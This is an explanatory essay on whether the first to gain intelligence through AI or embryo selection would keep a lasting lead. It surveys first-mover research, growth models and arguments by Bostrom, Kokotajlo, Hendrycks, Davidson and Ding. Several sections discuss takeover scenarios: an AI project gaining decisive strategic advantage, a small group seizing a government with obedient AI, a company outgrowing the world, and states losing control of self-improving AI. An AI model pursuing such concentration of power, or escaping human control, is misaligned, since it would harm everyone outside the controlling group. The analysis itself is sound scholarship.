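# Would the first to gain intelligence through AI or genetics keep a lasting advantage?

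## What it means for an early lead to last

Two technologies could let one country, firm or group raise its intellectual capacity well above that of its rivals. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would do work that now needs skilled people. Reproductive genetics would act more slowly, by helping parents have children of higher ability. People who study these technologies disagree over whether the first to succeed would keep its lead. Some expect rivals to copy the leader within a few years, as they have copied most earlier inventions. Others think intelligence is different because whoever has more of it can use it to gain still more, so rivals might never catch up.

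The disagreement matters to anyone choosing whether to race, wait or share. A government that expects an early lead to fade can wait while others make the mistakes, then buy or copy what works. It also loses little by sharing, since rivals would soon have the technology anyway. If it instead expects the lead to be permanent, it has reason to hurry, keep its results secret, and perhaps skip safety work that would delay it by months.

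Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do, as a series of strategic moves by the United States and China. RAND, the American research organisation that published the paper, has compared the two countries' choice in its newsletter to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Each country might likewise push ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. How justified that fear is depends largely on whether the edge would last. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models this question and warns that governments may overreact to leads that would have faded, or overlook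 the conditions that make a lead durable.

### Being first, being ahead, staying ahead

Being first means doing something before anyone else, and it is harder to establish than it sounds. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* points out that Apple did not really invent the personal computer and that Microsoft bought DOS, its famous early operating system, from someone else. Both companies grew so much bigger than the actual pioneers that people forgot them.

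A *lead* is the distance between the first mover and the next-best rival at a given moment, measured in time, capability or income. Whether a lead lasts can depend on the measure. Suppose a follower stays exactly six months behind the leader on the same path. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If progress speeds up until capability grows sixteenfold every year, the leader becomes four times as capable, so the lead in capability has nearly tripled even though the lead in time is still six months. The lead in income can change differently from both, because firms may take years to put a better tool to use.

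A *first-mover advantage* is any benefit that comes from acting before others, whether or not it lasts. A *lasting advantage* is a lead that rivals cannot close by their own efforts over decades. A *follower* is a rival who starts later and may copy, buy or improve on what the leader did. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to those who do not have it, through sale, publication, imitation, migration or theft.

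### What pioneers gain and what followers gain

The best-known account of why going first might help comes from business research. Around 1980, the standard advice to firms was to be first. At Stanford in 1986, the industrial economist Marvin Lieberman and the marketing scholar David Montgomery argued about that advice and discovered that they understood it differently. Their 1988 paper, *First-Mover Advantages*, surveyed the existing studies and sorted the pioneer's gains into three kinds.

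Technological leadership comes from patents, winning research races, and the learning curve, which is the fall in costs as a producer gains experience. A drug company that patents a new molecule can keep copies off the market until the patent runs out. Pre-emption of scarce assets means taking something that only one firm can have. For example, many of the small southern towns Walmart chose for its early stores could support only one large discount store. Switching costs fall on the customer. A business with ten years of accounts in one software package and a staff trained to use it will not move to a slightly better package.

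Lieberman's later encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage* (2010), adds network effects to this list as a separate source of advantage, where customers want the product that other customers already have. Lieberman had also come to doubt pre-emption, writing that it seldom confers a large advantage in practice. Skilled people are an especially hard asset to keep, since a rival can hire them away.

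Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending on research, infrastructure and teaching buyers what the product is for. Other companies had already introduced parents to disposable diapers by the time Procter & Gamble launched Pampers. Followers also benefit from entering after uncertainty has cleared. In office copying, 3M's Thermofax machines needed coated paper, and Xerox later introduced a machine that used plain paper, the format that won. Finally, followers can start with newer equipment, while established firms have old equipment to pay off and old habits to unlearn. When European mobile networks moved from second-generation to third-generation technology, the second-generation pioneers lost their advantage in both market share and profit, according to research described in UCLA Anderson Review.

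In *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) reviewed the evidence again, ten years after their 1988 paper, and found it no more favorable to pioneers. They concluded that first-mover advantages fade over time, although they are larger when the first competitor takes longer to arrive. Price and advertising had stronger effects than order of entry. Lieberman and Montgomery suspected that the advantages of following might be as important as those of going first, and they saw no simple rule for managers.

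Two studies that Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed show why earlier research had looked so favourable to pioneers. Vanderwerf and Mahon pooled 90 tests from 22 studies and checked each for four methodological choices, such as measuring success by market share and ignoring the skills a firm had before it entered. A test with none of the four had an 8 percent chance of finding a benefit from pioneering, while a test with all four had a 99 percent chance. Golder and Tellis traced 36 product categories through old books and periodicals to find out who had really sold each product first. They found that 47 percent of these pioneers had failed, and that the median pioneer had led its market for only five years. Firms that led early without necessarily being first had a failure rate of 8 percent. Lieberman and Montgomery thought these figures depended partly on how widely one draws a market. Xerox,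 for example, could be called a late entrant in copiers or the pioneer of the plain-paper copier. More recently, shortly before his retirement, Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well."

This evidence is a good reason to doubt claims that being first is valuable in itself, but it is weaker evidence about AI or genetics. Most of it concerns American firms selling ordinary products, such as disposable diapers, that don't help their makers do research. People both hope and worry that higher intelligence would help those who have it increase it further. Of the gains on the 1988 list, only the learning curve works at all like this, and it usually flattens out.

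### The gap equation

A single number can stand for the balance of all these forces. Let *G* be the size of the gap between leader and follower, and let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the rate at which the gap changes each year in proportion to its own size:

dG/dt = λG, and therefore G(t) = G₀ × e^(λt)

Here G₀ is the gap at the start and *t* is time in years. The gap shrinks when λ is negative and widens when λ is positive. Copying, free-riding and the movement of skilled people lower λ, while switching costs, learning and reinvested profits raise it. Sytsma uses an equation of this form in a larger model that also tracks how widely each side uses AI and how much hardware it owns.

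At λ = −0.14, a value Sytsma offers for intuition, the gap shrinks as e^(−0.14t), so it halves in 0.693 / 0.14 years, or just under five. At λ = +0.14, it doubles in the same time. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so halving a gap means taking the square root of the ratio between the two sides, and doubling it means squaring the ratio. If λ is −0.14, a leader who starts twice as productive as the follower is about 1.4 times as productive after five years and 1.2 times after ten. If λ is +0.14, the same leader is four times as productive after five years and more than sixteen times after ten.

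Over long periods, the sign of λ matters far more than the size of the first lead. If λ is −0.14, a leader who starts twice as productive is only 10 percent ahead after fourteen years, whereas if λ is +0.14, a leader who starts 10 percent ahead is twice as productive after the same time.

The equation also gives a rough estimate of the income a country loses by coming second. If λ is −0.14, the leader's extra income, summed over all future years, equals about seven years of the starting gap (1 divided by 0.14). For a 10 percent lead, that is about 70 percent of one year's income, if incomes otherwise stay level. A country might well accept such a loss to avoid a dangerous race, but if λ is above zero, the sum has no limit.

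A negative λ close to zero can still mean a lasting advantage in practice. At −0.02, the gap takes 35 years to halve, which is most of a working life. λ may also change over time. Followers may try harder as they fall further behind, and Sytsma notes that in a model with this feature, the gap could grow very large but eventually stop growing, instead of widening forever. A positive λ is best read as a claim about a period of years, and the length of that period is part of the dispute.

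### Two kinds of decisive advantage

Writers on AI use two terms for a lead that ends the contest. The older is *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a superiority in technology and other things large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Sytsma's term, *decisive economic advantage*, describes a state of competition in which an early lead widens by itself until the follower's policies cannot restore balance within any period that matters to it, unless there is a large outside shock.

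Bostrom's term describes a level of power at a given moment, while Sytsma's describes a direction of movement, roughly a λ that has turned positive, which may happen while the lead is still small. In a shorter essay of the same title, Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage "is not the same as being ahead." The terms also differ in subject, because Sytsma tracks gaps in productivity and income and leaves out armies, alliances and any wish to dominate. A country could therefore hold his kind of advantage and never use it against anyone.

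One kind of lasting lead can produce the other. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a speculative essay, explores whether the country leading in AI could reach Bostrom's threshold through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. One kind can also occur without the other. A leader whose advantage would have faded in five years might use it in the second year to disarm its rivals or seize what they need to catch up. A negative λ in the gap equation describes what happens if the leader lets the contest continue, so it does not protect a follower from a leader who ends it.

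### The two routes

On the AI route, a developer trains a model on large amounts of data using *compute*, the computing hardware and power available to train and run AI. The owner can then run many copies of the model at once, so the gain in thinking work arrives as fast as the hardware allows. Unlike genetics, AI could also produce an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. This would make λ for capability positive in the gap equation, provided that followers could not quickly copy the improvements.

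A lead in AI can belong to the maker of the leading model or to the people and firms who use it, and arguments about AI often confuse the two. A maker usually sells access, and its customers may include the competitors of its own country's industries. Some makers release an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A maker can therefore be far ahead of other makers while its users gain no edge, because their rivals have the same model. A country with no leading developer could also pull ahead in income by putting bought or downloaded models to work faster than the country that built them. Sytsma separates the two kinds of lead by tracking the quality of each side's AI separately from its deployment, meaning how far the economy has turned that quality into useful work. His essay applies this distinction to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of January 2025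 that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The efficiency gains behind it could close a gap between makers, but they would not by themselves close a gap in use or in data centres.

The genetic route to higher intelligence involves thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test results or schooling. A *polygenic score* combines the estimates into a prediction for one person by multiplying the number of copies they carry of each variant (none, one or two) by its estimated effect and adding the results. *Embryo selection* uses these scores in in vitro fertilisation (IVF), where doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. A clinic tests several embryos from the same parents, who then use the scores to choose which one to implant.

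Nucleus Genomics already offers predictions about embryos' height, eye color and even intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) notes that professional societies have warned that the method is not ready for clinical use. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) reports that the polygenic scores behind such predictions work less well among members of one family than in the general population. This would limit the size of any lead, because parents always choose between embryos from one family. Selection can also only pick among the variants that the two parents already carry.

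*Germline editing* would remove that last limit. It changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in a way that is inherited, and could in principle insert variants that neither parent has. This would be difficult for a trait like intelligence because each variant does so little that a large effect would need a great many accurate changes in one embryo.

In vitro gametogenesis, the making of eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, would also strengthen selection by providing more embryos to choose from. An IVF patient usually has a handful, but with eggs made in the laboratory she might have hundreds. Scientists could also derive new eggs and sperm from the best embryos and repeat the process, producing several generations without a birth. *New Paper*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute notice about work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, calls this iterated embryo selection. The basic step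 has worked in mice since 2016, when Katsuhiko Hayashi turned skin cells into eggs that produced healthy pups. It remains incomplete in humans. In June 2026 the company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* that it had made early human egg cells from blood cells but had not yet grown them to maturity. Work on sperm is at a similar point. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers grew human cells into an early stage of sperm production inside mice but could not bring them to full maturity.

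All of these methods produce babies, who need about two decades to become scientists or engineers. The methods also spread the lead differently from AI, because clinics sell to individual parents. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. The first to hold a genetic lead might therefore be a few thousand families scattered over several countries, and a nation would gain one only if many of its citizens used the technology.

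## The case that a lead in AI would grow

In 2014, Bostrom argued that a decisive lead in AI would depend on how far the leading project is ahead of its nearest rival and how long the *takeoff* lasts. The takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the takeoff takes less time than the rival needs to catch up to where the leader began it, the leader reaches superintelligence before any other project starts its own takeoff.

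To gauge how far a rival might trail the leader, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight. The second country trailed the first by between one month and five years. A takeoff lasting hours or days would be over before a rival that far behind had begun its own. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects could go through it together, and none would necessarily get far ahead. If it lasted some months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

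Two projects may end up unequal even if their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months before the follower. The first nine months are slow because people still do most of the work of improving the system. The system then reaches the *crossover point*, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined, and it becomes superintelligent within three more months. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover.

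Bostrom also gave a simple model of growth after the crossover:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Here *I* is the system's capability, which also measures the effort it puts into improving itself, and *c* is the constant effort from outside. The final *I* reflects an assumption that improvement gets easier as the system becomes more capable. Suppose outside effort alone would double capability every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the outside effort, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just before 18 months have passed since the crossover, the system is a thousand times as capable as it was then. A project three months behind on the same path would have 89 percent of the leader's capability when the leader reached the crossover, but less than 1 percent when the leader was a thousand times as capable. Bostrom offered the model as an illustration and conceded that nobody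 knew how hard it would be to improve an AI at this stage. The formula implies infinite capability at month 18, but physical limits would stop the growth before it became infinite.

Rivals might copy the leader's discoveries, and Bostrom accepted that this would normally hold a leader back. But he doubted that copying gets easier as the gap widens. A follower that is far enough behind may lack the knowledge or equipment to use what it copies. AIs doing research would also leak less than human researchers, since a rival can't hire them away or bribe them.

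Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted part of this argument in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if people suddenly reassessed what AI research was worth. But Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change were slower.

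### Dominance without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a slower takeoff would not rule out domination. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a chance of 30 percent or more that a single AI project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

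Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. None had that chance because none was ever 30 years ahead of all the others. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead at the old pace.

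Kokotajlo thought a project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets then has the most to work with, even if its rivals together discover more, and it adds to its secrets faster than any one of them. Kokotajlo expected leaks to become only slightly more common, since people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. A leading project could also afford to keep its discoveries off the market, because investors and parent companies already let AI companies lose money for years.

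In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration, and spying, sales and leaks cut a one-year lead to six months. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at the speeds he assumes, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

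Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then starts to innovate ten times faster, the same 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

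How the lead changes depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the lead in time stays fixed while the lead in ideas grows. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp, one of which stays three seconds behind the other while the distance between them grows. If instead 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public discoveries that anyone can use, the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

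Kokotajlo still believed that the lead needed for domination gets shorter as progress speeds up. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. When a reader suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "Maybe." If the reader was right, the mistake matters less, because a leader could lose months of its lead while its stock of secret ideas kept growing.

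Kokotajlo still wants to prevent any one group from getting too far ahead. He and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, now propose delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Automated research and strategic monopoly

A leader would depend less on public discoveries if its own AI did most of the research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term *intelligence recursion* for AIs designing the next generation of AIs without human help. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, so that 10,000 copies would work as fast as a million human researchers. They assume that overall progress becomes only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of AI development into one year. At that rate,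 a rival who started the same process six months later would start about four and a half years of ordinary progress behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two kinds of military superiority that might follow. With *subnuclear dominance*, a state could overpower its rivals with, for example, cyberattacks, but the rivals' nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. A *strategic monopoly* would remove even this protection and leave the rivals' fate up to the leader. AI might, for instance, locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defense that stops any retaliation. They also write that automated research might give a first-mover advantage lasting "for years—or indefinitely", even if it falls short of an intelligence explosion.

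*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. People who hold this view often compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb. For example, *The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, predicts a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons."

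The atomic bomb did not give the first country to have it a lasting monopoly. The United States was the only country with the bomb for just four years. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and others, attributes the end of the monopoly to restraint. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb, but the United States chose not to. The commentary suggests that restraint might be harder with superintelligence, because its owner could perhaps bring down a rival government without bloodshed. The first to get it would have a strong incentive to use it immediately, which would give anyone about to come second a strong reason to stop them.

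Hendrycks and colleagues think a monopoly is possible but do not recommend trying for one. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. They also think a state running automated research at full speed would probably lose control of its AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (August 2025), Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought describes how a country might come to dominate through economic growth alone. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more of them, which would produce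 more output to build still more, so its growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates the idea with this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1, with *k* = 0.01 and no trade or copying between them:

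| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2% | 1.0 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 20.0 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.8% | 11 |

The larger economy's share of the total rises from 67 to 92 percent, but its lead in time stays at exactly 50 years. The smaller economy follows the same path, like the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp, and reaches size 2 in year 50. The formula can't hold forever, since it makes the larger economy infinite in year 50.

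A country would have to double its economy every couple of years to produce nearly all of the world's output this way. Davidson finds it plausible that the stock of machines and AI workers could double within weeks with the most advanced technology possible.

The first is trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, and the larger bloc pulls ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead of the rest. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio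 of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

One objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips involves many steps in many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson is not convinced by this objection. He accepts that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third, but a country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that kept it ahead.

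Davidson finds only the third objection, diffusion, "fairly convincing". Copying existing technology helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Even the announcement of o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by using more computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. If a company sells access to its AI, foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. Buyers can also take apart a chip or a robot to see how it works.

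The incentive to trade would also make the lead harder to keep. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. The American government could prevent this only by blocking sales that made its own citizens richer.

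Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to do this, by extending their existing limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try, using obedient AI to run the government. He says he is more uncertain about diffusion than about anything else in the essay.

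The last objection is that forming one bloc would set a precedent for forming smaller ones. Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks people might join anyway if they shared an ideology that no smaller group was likely to rally around, such as a commitment to democracy. This would be less of a problem for a single country, because its government could stop any part of the economy from breaking away.

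### Making the lead permanent

Faster growth alone might not give a lasting advantage, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would eventually catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by seizing resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have a far larger economy than anyone else.

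A lead could become lasting even if each country took space resources only in proportion to its output. A country with 90 percent of world output would take 90 percent of the resources. Its share would not rise, but the others could no longer catch up just by learning the same technology. A country with 60 percent of output might take more than 90 percent of the resources if the first to arrive could claim everything. Davidson leaves open whether this would happen. Other countries might see it coming and act to protect their share.

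Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips before others caught up. Before losing that monopoly, it would need to own more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months.

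Davidson therefore considers this unlikely, although he later raised his estimate because such a company might have much better AI than the first AGI. A company would also find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals. But it could succeed only if its government didn't intervene, and Davidson notes that the government would have very strong security reasons to intervene.

### How a fixed delay becomes a wider income gap

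Davidson's example needs one economy to start out larger, but in Latham-Proença's model (*Catch-up growth after AI*, 2026), a delay in adopting AI is enough to open a gap between two economies that start out equal. He developed the model for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to study what happens to poorer countries when AI speeds up growth in rich ones.

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Firms automate a task once a machine costs less than a worker, and machines get cheaper every year. Poorer countries automate each task later because their wages are lower and machines often cost more to finance and run there. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages as they do in rich countries, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years (3 × log₂10).

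Latham-Proença assumes that the poorer country eventually gets the same boost to growth, but later. He then compares two futures for the same group of countries, one with the delay and one without. At any moment, the gap between them (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their incomes) equals the total boost that the future without the delay has received over the length of the delay. Since the boost is rising, that total rises too. The gap stops widening only when both futures have the full boost, at which point the income ratio is

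e^(B × D)

where *B* is the full boost to annual growth and *D* is the delay in years.

In the central case, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and the delay is ten years. The full boost is 0.16, so the ratio reaches e^(0.16 × 10) = e^1.6, or 4.95. By year 25, the poorer countries have only about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. In the gap equation, λ is above zero for 25 years and then falls to zero.

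The ten-year delay is based on research by the economists Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri, who studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast adopters, and cellphones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively once they have them. He has less evidence for the growth rate of 18 percent, which comes from a simulation of full automation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Latham-Proença does not present it as a forecast. If machines take over only half of the tasks that people now do, growth rises to 7.7 percent, which would lower the final ratio to about 1.8.

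The ratio would also be far smaller between close rivals. If one leading country got the same boost six months after another, its income would end up only about 8 percent lower. A six-month delay would produce the central case's fivefold gap only if incomes grew about 25-fold a year. A decisive lead between close rivals therefore requires a much longer delay or growth far faster than any in this model.

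The model also leaves out trade, migration and investment between countries, any of which could narrow or widen the gap, and it includes nothing that would close the gap after year 25. Latham-Proença describes four ways the gap could develop from there. It would stay the same if growth stayed high everywhere, and widen if the boost kept growing. It would close slowly if the boost faded, because followers would still be getting the boost after it had ended for the leaders. It could also close while growth was still high, if followers began to grow faster than leaders. He thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy freely, because the owners of machines charge for them and delivery takes time.

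## The case that a lead in AI would fade

Most scenarios in which an AI lead keeps growing require progress to become much faster than it has ever been. But AI might turn out to be an important but more ordinary technology. In 2023 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that being first with such a technology rarely gives a country lasting power.

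Alexander thinks electricity, cars and computers did not change the overall balance of power, except perhaps for the short time in the Second World War when Britain was using codebreaking machines to read German messages. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his base at Menlo Park did not become "a second Rome", and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota now matters as much as the companies they founded. Britons and Americans did most of the early work on computers, and the world's chip manufacturing is now centred on Taiwan.

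Some readers objected that countries had treated several of these technologies as races at the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 271*, Alexander conceded that any technology with military uses is "more than zero a race", but he still thought AI would usually be a race only in the way stealth aircraft are. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs because there was no slightly worse version of the atomic bomb, but when it built stealth bombers, they had planes that were only somewhat easier to detect. A country two years behind in AI would likewise have a somewhat worse AI.

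Alexander claims that a two-year lead in AI would be of little use, not that leads will be short. Such a lead might decide a war that broke out at the wrong moment, but otherwise the follower could steal the technology and catch up. But whether two years is a small gap depends on the pace of progress. At the speeds Kokotajlo considered, two years of progress would equal 20 to 200 years of the Industrial Revolution, long enough to make a nineteenth-century navy obsolete.

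Alexander makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI passes some threshold and then improves itself enormously within days. In his example, China is six months ahead of the United States one evening and has fusion power and starships the next morning. He doubts this will happen, because compute often limits progress. He also thinks that whoever crossed the threshold would probably lose control of the AI, since there would be no time to fix its faults at one level before it reached the next. There is therefore little reason to think the race is crucial without a fast takeoff, and anyone who expects one should worry about control first. This argument leaves out slower routes to dominance, such as Davidson's, in which a country outgrows the others over some years.

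### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a theory of why inventors so often fail to keep their advantage. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving for a long time and come to be used in almost every industry. Most of their benefits come only after people have changed many other things to suit them.

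Electric motors are the standard example of a technology that took decades to have its full effect. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large motor saved little energy. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which meant redesigning how they distributed power. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

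Because the gains depend on so many separate changes, Ding expects the country that spreads a technology most widely to benefit more than the one that invents it. To spread it, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to particular businesses. Wellisz (2024), reviewing the book for the International Monetary Fund in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, concludes from it that no single country can monopolise a technology as general as AI.

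Ding goes through his main historical cases in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Britain industrialised ahead of its rivals more because its mechanics were more skilled on average than because of inventors like James Watt. In the late nineteenth century, Germany exported the most advanced chemicals, but the United States became the most productive economy by using interchangeable parts to make everything from sewing machines to bicycles. Universities across the country helped by training mechanical engineers. The Soviet Union later spent heavily on research and trained many scientists, but its planned economy was bad at spreading their discoveries.

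Japan is the most recent case. In the 1980s it won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It reached about 90 percent of American productivity and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that it stalled because it trained too few software engineers to bring computers into the rest of its economy. He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part, and it is hard to tell from one country how much each contributed.

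Some kinds of lead may last. In each of Ding's cases a country did pull ahead, and its advantage was in using the technology. The theory suggests that a country is more likely to keep a lead if its hospitals, factories and small firms learn to use AI before those elsewhere than if it relies on having the best AI laboratory, because widespread use is hard for a rival to copy.

### What electricity did for armies

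A country might still turn an early lead into military power before its rivals could adapt. In *Engines of Power* (2021; final version 2023), Ding and Dafoe looked at the case of electricity.

The electrical technologies that mattered in war were searchlights, telegraphs, radio and systems for aiming all of a ship's guns together, not the superweapons people at the time expected. One magazine predicted in 1911 that waves of electricity would consume everything for hundreds of miles. Armed forces took decades to adopt the technologies that did matter. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but only about half of its battle fleet could fire them from a central control point by 1914. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because senior officers at sea saw it as a threat to their authority.

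Being first can help very little, as Russia's military use of electricity shows. In 1904 Russian forces jammed Japanese radio signals, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders, and they captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. The Russian military had tried hard to promote electricity, but the country had no strong electrical industry and the military bought essential parts abroad.

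Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which might alone explain the difference. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compared the two countries' submarines, a narrower technology that needs fewer kinds of skill. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, and some of Russia's were as good as any in the world. This supports their explanation, but it is a single comparison, and even Russia's submarines relied on German engines.

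The first implication for AI is that its military effects would arrive slowly. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, armed forces might still be adapting to it around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe mention some evidence that these delays have shortened with newer technologies, so the date is very uncertain.

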